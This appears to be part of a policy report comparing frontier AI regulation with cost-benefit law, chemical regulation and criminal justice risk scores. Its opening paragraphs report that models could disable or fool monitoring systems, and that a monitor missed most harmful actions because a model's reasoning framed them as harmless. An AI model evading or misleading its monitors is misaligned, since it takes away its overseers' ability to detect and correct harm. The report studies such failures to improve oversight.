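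Monitoring software makes mistakes too. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that models could disable or fool them. In a later check, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the actions as having no real stakes. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

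METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. The findings could improve the next round of tests, as they did at Anthropic, which has added a similar exercise to its pre-release testing.

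The Code requires a signatory to reassess a model and update its Model Report after a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one, after a material change in how people use the model, or when new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

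If researchers showed that a widely used biology test misses an important ability, a signatory of the Code that had relied on the test would have to revisit its assessment of a model already on sale. Under SB 53, which ties reports to new or modified models, a developer could leave its published report unchanged unless it had promised more in its own framework. Even a prompt reassessment helps only if the developer can still restrict the model, and no developer can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

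## Must the benefits of a release be weighed against its risks?

As of December 2026, no law in force on frontier models requires a developer to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would make this comparison the standard that outside verifiers apply to the largest developers. American law has used cost-benefit analysis for decades, but mostly to test the government's own rules.

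### Justifying a rule

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires federal agencies to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. Agencies must send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, and write a fuller analysis if a rule would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the $100 million threshold in January 2025. Trump kept the order but extended its review to most independent agencies and told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one.

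Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Commerce Department proposed minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. If complying cost each of five developers $30 million a year, the rule would cost $150 million a year, and the department would have to estimate the benefits to the public. It would make this estimate once for the whole industry. The order does not require a cost-benefit analysis of each model, and it would not normally cover an emergency order against a single developer, because an emergency order of that kind is not a general rule.

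A duty to justify a release would require someone to weigh one product before people use it, as regulators do with medicines.

### What makes a risk unreasonable?

A law can introduce a weighing of benefits against risks by using the word "reasonable" or "unreasonable". California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releases that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm, and SB 1047 would also have required "reasonable care". These words imply that some risks are reasonable. In negligence cases, American courts often decide whether a risk is reasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it.

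The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that this depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

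B < P × L.

If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a filter would cut the chance that a model causes a $1 trillion loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected loss falls from $100 million to $50 million, so a developer that refuses to install the filter is negligent if it costs $10 million, but not if it costs $80 million.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and judges usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. A developer under SB 1047 would therefore have had to guess how a court might later judge its decision. Hand's formula also applies to one precaution at a time. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, has a broader test, under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it. The FRONTIER Act's test is closer to the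 Restatement's.

### The test in the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill, an independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether a very large developer's protections achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House text defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. The June draft that preceded the bill held verifiers to a standard with the same name, according to the sponsors' summary.

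The same test would apply when the government grants or revokes an IVO's licence, but the bill does not make passing it a condition of release. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they set risk thresholds and decide whether to release a model, but the bill does not list benefits among the topics a framework must cover. Nobody would have to apply the test for a large developer below the top tier.

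The Commerce Secretary also would not have to consider benefits before issuing an emergency order, which requires only an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO, by contrast, would have to refer a model to the Secretary only if the model poses such a risk and also fails the benefit-risk test. An IVO that believed a model's benefits outweighed the risk would not have to refer it, though the Secretary could still issue an order without a referral.

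The test can also be less demanding than ordinary negligence law. If the model in the filter example brings $5 billion in benefits, an IVO could find that these outweigh its expected loss of $100 million and accept the developer's protections without the $10 million filter, even though the filter would prevent $50 million in expected harm. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could prevent this by requiring every framework to include cheap and effective protections.

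Trahan's later revision may have changed the definition. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, which suggests that developers and verifiers would still have a lot of discretion.

### Whose benefits count, and who estimates them?

The July text refers to the benefits "of a frontier model" without saying who must receive them. They might include the developer's profits, the time customers save, new medicines, or a military advantage for the United States. An IVO that counts only what customers gain beyond the price they pay will reach a much lower figure than one that also counts the developer's revenue and hoped-for discoveries. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would suffer in a catastrophe.

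The comparison also favours release because the developer may count benefits of every kind, while the IVO only has to count catastrophic risk. The bill defines this risk much as the state laws do, so the everyday harms described earlier, such as thousands of small frauds, would not count against release. A model could therefore pass the test while doing more harm than good overall.

The bill also does not specify what the release should be compared with. If a competitor's model already does most of the same work, the new model provides only the additional benefits. And a company that finds a problem can usually release the model later. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $5 billion a year, and a month of extra testing would lower the chance of a $1 trillion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Waiting a month would give up about $420 million in benefits but reduce the expected loss by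 $500 million, so waiting is better. Yet an immediate release still passes the test, because the $5 billion in benefits exceeds the $1 billion expected loss.

Catastrophic risk covers both deaths and property damage, so an IVO that wants a single total must put a dollar value on lives. The bill neither sets such a value nor forbids using one. US agencies routinely use them; the Department of Transportation, for example, values preventing one death at more than $13 million, which would make 50 deaths equivalent to more than $650 million.

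Advocates disagree about who would make these judgements. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to release risky systems. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the June draft, says instead that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would set the level of acceptable risk together with other agencies and outside experts.

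The July text mostly supports Carson, because the developer can release a model before the IVO has judged it. The IVO then uses measures it proposed itself. The Under Secretary must approve those measures and set minimum requirements for assessments, so the government has some control, but the bill does not require the government to publish a common method for estimating benefits. The bill provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, which would advise on licensing IVOs, but mentions none on benefits.

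Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that the bill sets "one public standard" and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. Their argument is good for test methods, which change quickly, but weaker for value judgements, such as whether to count a company's profits as a benefit, because those don't become outdated when models improve. If two verifiers answer such questions differently, they can reach opposite verdicts on the same model while both following the law.

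An IVO could check some of a developer's claims about benefits. It would have a right to the developer's records, so it could compare sales forecasts for earlier models with actual sales. It could also run trials to measure how much time a model saves. Outsiders could not easily repeat this work, because the developer may remove trade secrets from the published report and the Under Secretary's copies are exempt from freedom of information requests. Claims about future scientific discoveries would be hard for anyone to check.

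### Five billion dollars against a trillion

Suppose the developer, the IVO and the government agree that releasing a model is worth $5 billion and that the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. To weigh the benefit against the risk, they then need only the probability of the catastrophe.

| Chance of a $1 trillion loss | Expected loss | Benefits minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $4.9 billion |
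| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $5 billion | Zero |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | −$5 billion |

The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the loss, which here is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe passes easily, but one with a 1 in 100 chance fails because its expected loss is twice the benefit.

Nobody can measure this probability well. An assessor might split it into three guesses: a 10% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack, a 10% chance that the model gives the group decisive help, and a 1% chance that the attack causes the full loss. The product is 1 in 10,000. If each guess is too low by a factor of 3.7, the true probability is slightly above 1 in 200, and the model fails. Errors of that size are easy to make when estimating the probability of events that have never happened.

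Past releases won't resolve this either. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, it would take about 600 comparable releases without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe per release is below 1 in 200. Developers have released far fewer frontier models than that, and each new model is more capable than the ones before it.

Asking more experts may not help. Suppose 100 experts have equal weight, and 50 estimate the chance at 1 in 100 and 50 at 1 in 10,000. The average gives an expected loss of $5.05 billion, so the model fails. If one expert switches from the higher estimate to the lower, the expected loss falls to $4.95 billion and the model passes.

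The word "ensure" in the bill's definition might resolve some of these cases. An IVO could read it as requiring benefits to outweigh the risk even if the risk is at the high end of its plausible range. The model above would then fail, since that range includes 1 in 100. Another IVO might use its best single estimate and pass the model. The bill does not specify which reading is right.

The calculation is still useful when the estimated risk is far from the threshold. If nobody with relevant knowledge puts the risk above 1 in 100,000, the assessor can be confident that it is below 1 in 200 without knowing the exact figure. Weighing works worst for the most capable models, because experts disagree most about their risks.

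Fathom points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice. But a verifier's track record is little evidence of how well it assesses the risk of rare catastrophes. If it wrongly passes a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, no catastrophe will occur 99 times out of 100. If one does occur, the verifier can reply that the chance really was 1 in 10,000 and that everyone was unlucky.

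The result can also depend on who weighs the benefits against the risks. Suppose the developer has total assets of $100 billion and expects $2 billion of profit from the release. At a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is at most $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than it has. On average, the developer profits from the release, although society loses $5 billion.

### Fixed limits and comparisons

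A legislature could instead set a maximum level of risk, whatever the benefits. For example, it could forbid releasing any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A developer could not then justify a dangerous release by promising a cure for cancer. The limit could also account for how risks add up across releases. If developers made 100 releases a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and benefits of $5 billion, every release would pass the benefit-risk test, but the chance of at least one catastrophe during the year would be nearly 10%.

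However, a fixed risk limit doesn't avoid the problem of measuring the probability of harm. It may also block a model that would prevent more harm than it causes, such as one that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung discuss the trade-off between benefits and risks in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much, more principled than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates improve.

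Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether novices complete half the steps of a dangerous procedure with a model's help, but they cannot test whether the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Setting a capability threshold still involves weighing benefits against risks, because whoever chooses half the steps rather than a third is deciding how much danger to accept. Such a threshold also does not account for how many people would attempt the procedure or how well the developer's filters work. It suits misuse better than loss of control, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

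A developer may also argue that its model adds little risk because people can already use a similar one. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements under certain conditions if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The argument has some merit, since withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer is allowed to add 10% to the risk of the models already available, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though no single release raised it much. Such a rule also rewards whoever releases a dangerous model first.

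The July FRONTIER Act is ambiguous about this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", which a developer might read as excluding anything a rival's chatbot offers. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information from sources "other than a foundation model", which suggests Congress would not accept a competitor's model as an excuse. That is the better rule, because it stops each release from raising the baseline of risk for judging the next.

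For the most severe risks, a public capability threshold seems a better basis for the release decision than a benefit-risk calculation. Setting the threshold also requires a value judgement, but legislators or regulators can make that judgement openly, before a particular company has billions of dollars at stake.

### The asbestos ban

To restrict or ban a chemical under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove that the chemical presented an "unreasonable risk" and use the "least burdensome" means that gave adequate protection. The EPA interpreted "unreasonable" as requiring it to weigh the chemical's harm against its benefits and the costs of regulation.

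In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a fibre that causes cancer when people inhale it. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected to the EPA's analysis. The agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing. It had not properly examined milder options, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, or whether substitutes might be harmful too, for example if brakes without asbestos caused more car accidents. The judges also looked at each product separately. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people than several of the banned products over the same period. Banning asbestos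 pipe would have cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life saved, a cost they thought Congress could not have intended.

Some of these criticisms were fair, since the money spent on replacing pipes might have saved more lives elsewhere. But the effect went far beyond asbestos, as the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under this part of the law until 2019. The EPA had strong evidence about asbestos, including decades of deaths among workers, while a regulator who had to prove that a new AI model's risks outweighed its benefits would have much less evidence.

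### Removing costs from the risk finding

In 2016 Congress split the decision into two steps. The EPA first decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, the agency must act, and it considers costs and benefits when choosing how. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" requirement, set deadlines, and let the agency grant temporary exemptions for critical uses.

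After Congress took costs out of the first step, the EPA still needed some way to decide which risks are unreasonable. In practice, it relied on something close to a fixed risk threshold. For cancer among workers, the benchmark is generally a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. The EPA could use such a threshold because researchers had measured how often people exposed to asbestos fall ill.

In December 2020 the EPA found that chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States, presented an unreasonable risk. It banned the remaining uses in March 2024. Costs affected the timetable, and some chlorine manufacturers got up to 12 years to replace their asbestos equipment. Industry groups challenged the ban in court. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but abandoned that plan the following month.

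The reform therefore made bans possible again, but they were still slow. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from excluding costs from the risk finding, because Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement at the same time. By 2024, a ban also meant giving up fewer benefits, because American companies had stopped using asbestos in most products.

One advantage of using the two steps for frontier models is that technical experts could judge how dangerous a model is without knowing how profitable it might be. An accountable official could then weigh the benefits when choosing between a ban, a delay and access for selected users. The FRONTIER Act's test instead gives both judgements to the same private verifier. However, the first of the two steps would need a threshold for unreasonable risk, and AI has no measured illness rate from which to derive one.

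Congress has since considered raising the standard of proof for new chemicals, which the EPA reviews before companies may make them. A House committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), posted by House Energy and Commerce Democrats, would let the agency find an unreasonable risk only if it is also "more likely than not" that the risk will occur. It is unclear whether the harm itself must be probable. If it must, a similar clause in a law on frontier models would exclude nearly every catastrophic risk. The model with a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion, but its risk would not meet the standard because the loss is unlikely to happen.

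## What do criminal justice laws say about risk assessment instruments?

Most American criminal justice laws on risk scores let officials consider a score but require them to make the decision themselves. Some also require officials to check how well the scores predicted what people later did, and to publish how the scoring works. Few state how accurate or fair a score must be, or who sets the cutoff for "low risk".

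Checking a score is possible because missed court dates and new arrests, unlike catastrophes caused by AI, are common.

### From a few facts to a predicted rate

An actuarial score combines facts about a person into a number. As the U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) explains, the simplest instruments add up factors, while newer ones use regression or machine learning to weight them. Some instruments use more than 100 factors and others fewer than ten.

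Suppose a county builds a bail score from its past cases. It gives two points for an earlier missed court date, two for another pending charge and one for being under 23. Of the 1,000 defendants it released with four points, 300 missed a court date or were arrested again. The county therefore predicts a 30% chance of either outcome for the next defendant with four points. It cannot tell whether this defendant resembles the 300 or the 700. It also has no outcomes for the people it kept in jail, so it has to assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score.

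Cut-offs then turn the number into a category. For example, federal prisons use a score called PATTERN to predict reoffending. *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets*, from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, lists 8 to 38 points on the general scale as low risk for women and 39 to 52 as medium. Breaking a prison rule within the past three months adds six points, and completing two or three programmes subtracts four. A woman with 42 points who has completed no programmes can lower her score to 38 by finishing two, which makes her low risk if her separate score for violence is also low.

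### What AUC measures

Researchers usually report a score's accuracy as the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Suppose two people with new arrests scored 8 and 4, and three people without scored 6, 3 and 2. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives six pairs. The person with a new arrest has the higher score in five of them, all but the pair scoring 4 and 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

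The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the county doubled every predicted rate, telling judges 60% instead of 30%, the AUC would stay the same although every prediction would be wrong. The AUC also doesn't determine where the cut-offs should go. A law that required only a high AUC would regulate neither the accuracy of the predicted rates nor the choice of cut-offs.

### Laws that require, allow or limit a score

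The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists Kentucky, Ohio and Pennsylvania among the states that had passed laws to bring risk assessments into sentencing. Other states, such as Louisiana, allowed judges to use them. Kentucky and New Jersey require risk scores in bail cases, but the judge still decides.

Laws more often limit what a score may predict or affect than ban the instruments outright. New York's bail law, as passed in 2019, let judges consider a prediction that a defendant would miss court, but did not let them base release decisions on a prediction of danger to the public. In a 2018 letter, more than 100 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed any use of the instruments before trial, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*.

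States also disagree about which facts a score may use. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a consensus against using race but none on sex or age. Pennsylvania's rules explicitly allow sex and age as factors, while New Jersey forbids release recommendations that discriminate by gender.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included a score from COMPAS, a commercial instrument made by Northpointe, that rated him a high risk on all three of the instrument's scales. The report warned that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor still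 urged the judge to use the score in sentencing. The judge cited it, along with the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. He also argued that the score judged him as a member of a group and improperly took his sex into account.

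The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but limited how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must include these limits and five warnings:

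- Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret, so the court cannot see how it weighs the factors.
- The score can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and such instruments need constant monitoring as populations change.
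- Its makers designed COMPAS for decisions by prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The fourth warning means the court allowed the use of an instrument without evidence that it worked in Wisconsin. Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found that its AUC for general reoffending met the conventional standard of 0.70, but its AUC for violence was lower.

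The limits are also hard to enforce. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community, but not when deciding whether to imprison them, and in a case like Loomis's these are nearly the same decision. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. Almost any judge could say the same, because a defendant with a high score usually has a long record that supports the same sentence. Nguyen and colleagues argue that judges have little incentive to question a score, since having the final say protects their decisions on appeal.

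### California's SB 36

California's SB 36, passed in 2019, regulates the risk assessment instruments used before trial. A local agency that uses one must validate it at least every three years with its own most recent data or, if it has none, data from a similar place in California. Wisconsin's judges had no such local study of COMPAS. The text enacted in 2019 set the first validation deadline at January 2021, while the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* gives July 2021.

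The agency must publish its validation studies and every item in the score, with its weight. It may choose only an instrument for which it can publish this information, which rules out any whose maker insists on secrecy. The Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, reports each year on the instrument's accuracy by race and sex, the share of released people at each risk level who return to court without a new charge, and how often judges depart from the recommendation. The last figure helps outsiders tell whether judges treat the score as one consideration or simply follow it.

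SB 36 requires much more of a bail score than SB 53 does of a test for catastrophic risk. But it defines "validate" as measuring accuracy and bias, without setting a standard for either. If a study finds that an instrument overstates the risk of Black defendants by ten percentage points, the agency has still validated it, and SB 36 lets the agency publish the study and keep using the score. The law also required the Judicial Council to recommend ways to reduce bias, and the council published its first recommendations in January 2023.

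### How Idaho dropped its test for bias

The Idaho Legislature considered a stricter rule in *House Bill No. 118* (2019), which, as introduced, would have barred the state and its counties from using a pretrial algorithm until they had shown it to be "free of bias". The bill defined this as predicting successfully at the same rate for legally protected groups as for everyone else, with balanced error rates.

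The bill's sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, said the House committee became "bogged down" in how to validate the absence of bias, MuckRock reported. Opponents also feared that a strict rule would block reforms that relied on the scores. Chaney told MuckRock, in *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, that he would rather give up the instruments than use biased ones, but he moved the amendment that replaced the requirement with transparency rules.

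Idaho's final law, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), contains no test for bias and no duty to validate a score. Some surveys of state laws still describe "free of bias" as a requirement in Idaho, apparently because they rely on the bill's first version. Both chambers amended the bill before the governor signed it on 28 March 2019, according to the Legislature's official history. The law makes public all the data and records that the builder used to build or validate the instrument. Defendants may review every calculation behind their own scores, and no company may invoke trade secrecy to withhold the records in court.

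These rights would have helped Loomis a lot. But a county could comply with the 2019 law by publishing the records of an instrument that nobody had tested locally. The Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024) partly addressed this problem. Since January 2025, Idaho courts may consider only instruments that the Supreme Court has approved, and they must stop using an instrument if nobody validates it locally within five years. The order does not define validation or mention bias.

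### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Idaho's committee had encountered a mathematical problem that became widely known through COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had more often rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race.

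ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, because ProPublica compared error rates while Northpointe relied on calibration, which means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Suppose an instrument labels people in two groups of 1,000, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
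| New arrests among people labelled high risk | 450 of 750 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| New arrests among people labelled low risk | 50 of 250 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| People with no new arrest whom the instrument labelled high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| People with a new arrest whom the instrument labelled low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The labels are perfectly calibrated, since "high risk" means a 60% chance of a new arrest in both groups. But a person who will not be arrested again is about four times as likely to be labeled high risk in group A as in group B.

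No cleverer formula can generally avoid this. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, v the share of its high-risk people who have one, and m the share of people with a new arrest whom the instrument missed. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without a new arrest whom it labelled high risk, is then

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

For group A, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 60%, and for group B, 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.5 = 14%. If v and m are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the instrument's high-risk labels are always right or it never labels a future offender high risk.

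Equalising the error rates instead means the high-risk label is no longer calibrated. Suppose the instrument correctly flags 70% of the people with a new arrest in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the others. A high-risk label then means a 78% chance of a new arrest in group A and 60% in group B, so judges who respond to the label in the same way for both groups are treating people with different risks the same.

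Idaho's draft seems to have required both kinds of equality, but it did not specify what predicting "successfully at the same rate" meant. If a high-risk label had to be equally reliable in every group, the draft would have banned practically any instrument wherever arrest rates differ. An instrument might have passed if only the overall share of correct predictions had to be equal. SB 36 requires studies of "any disparate effect or bias" but likewise defines neither term.

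A legislature therefore has to choose between calibration and equal false positive rates. Calibration lets officials interpret a score the same way for everyone, while equal false positive rates spread the burden of wrongful detention more evenly among people who would not have reoffended. The choice also depends on how much lawmakers trust the outcome data. If police arrest members of one group more often than others for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime that group commits.

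### Who sets the cut-offs

The cut-off determines how many people a score affects. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, developers typically set cut-offs when they build or revalidate an instrument. A statistician can calculate, for example, that people with six points have a 30% rate of new arrests, but whether that rate justifies detention depends on how one weighs a defendant's liberty against public safety.

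California's SB 10, signed in 2018, would have abolished cash bail and given risk categories direct legal force. Officials would have released most people with low scores and held those with high scores until a judge could see them. Local court rules would have governed many of the cases in between. The statute described the levels of risk in words, not percentages, so whoever set the cut-offs would have had considerable control over how many people stayed in jail.

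The bail industry, which SB 10 would have put out of business, financed a referendum, and voters rejected the law in November 2020 by about 56% to 44%. A "no" vote also kept cash bail, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of risk scores. Some civil rights groups that disliked cash bail also opposed SB 10 because they distrusted the scores. Counties could keep using the instruments under SB 36.

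### PATTERN and the First Step Act

The First Step Act of 2018, a federal law on prisons, goes further than any of these state laws. It required the Attorney General to consult an independent committee and develop a risk assessment system for everyone in federal prison, and to review, validate and publish the system every year. The resulting system, PATTERN, predicts whether someone will return to federal custody or be arrested again within three years of release. It has separate scales for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending.

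The category affects how long people stay in prison. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit for every 30 days in approved programmes or activities, and those who remain at minimum or low risk earn five more days. Over 360 days, someone in the higher categories can earn 120 days, while someone in the lower ones can earn up to 180. The act also generally lets only people in the lower two categories use their credits to leave prison early.

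*Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) describes how officials soon also used PATTERN scores to help decide who could leave prison early during the COVID-19 pandemic, a use that nobody had expected when the act passed.

The required revalidation exposed serious errors. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that two outside consultants checked the developers' data and code. They found, for example, that the data counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme, and counted people as completing other courses when they had only taken part. Correcting the data changed the weights for 37 of the 60 possible answers on the score sheets.

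About 11% of men and 10% of women in federal prison would have been in a different risk category with corrected weights. More than 4% of each group would have moved between low and medium risk, which affected their credits. The published score sheets also contained typing errors, and the federal Bureau of Prisons reassessed 1,745 people because of them. The Bureau kept the faulty weights until April 2022, more than a year after the consultants first reported the problem, while officials reviewed a new version.

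A separate check found mistakes by staff, whose hand-calculated category differed from the computer's for more than 20% of prisoners. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

The errors were not apparent from the AUCs, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.79 for the faulty version and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected one. They were found because the law required a yearly review and the consultants had access to the original data and code.

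The review also tested calibration, a form of fairness in which people of different races with the same score reoffend at the same rate. PATTERN often failed this test. Its general scale overstated the risk of Black women by 6% to 7% in relative terms, so a true reoffending rate of 50% would appear as about 53%. Some of its scales for violence understated the risk of both Black women and Black men.

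In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales for men and women. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the aims were to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities while still protecting the public. The change didn't affect anyone's score or the scales' AUC, but it made more people eligible, including a greater proportion of minority prisoners. The gaps between racial groups narrowed in every comparison except the one between white and Hispanic women, which stayed the same.

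The Justice Department acknowledged that the new cut-offs would "not directly correct" the differences in prediction. The cut-offs made access to credits more equal, but people of different races with the same score still reoffended at different rates. The act required the Attorney General to reduce disparities as far as possible, and moving the cut-offs was a quick way to do that. It also gave extra credits to people with a higher predicted rate of reoffending than before. An accountable official made that policy choice and explained it in public, whereas under the laws on frontier models each developer sets its own thresholds.

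Officials may not act on a corrected score. Federal auditors examined 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) reports that the Federal Bureau of Prisons had not applied all the credits earned by 71% of them.

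## What happened when courts were told to use risk assessments?

Judges followed the scores only part of the time, and results changed little. Kentucky's 2011 law slightly increased releases, but the effect faded. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but reoffending did not clearly fall. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that showing judges a score hardly changed their decisions. New Jersey sharply cut the number of people in jail before trial, but it nearly abolished cash bail at the same time as it introduced a score, so the score may explain little of the drop.

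### Kentucky's return to old habits

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges had to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, unless they gave a reason not to. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases.

Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Over the next few years, judges drifted back to their earlier practice and the increase eroded. The extra releases also led to more missed court dates and new offences. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she accounted for regional differences in trends. Her comparison of the periods before and after the law cannot rule out every other cause, since the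 same statute also changed the state's drug laws.

In July 2013 judges in all 120 Kentucky counties began using a new score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), designed by the Arnold Foundation. The foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime among defendants on pretrial release had fallen by close to 15% while releases had risen. Stevenson traced the apparent fall to cases that the courts had not yet resolved, in which defendants had had less time to commit a new offence. If 2% of released defendants offend each month, researchers who follow them for ten months will count about 20%, and those who follow them for eight and a half months will count 17%. Crime would appear to have fallen by 15% even though defendants were offending at the same monthly rate.

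### Virginia's sentencing score

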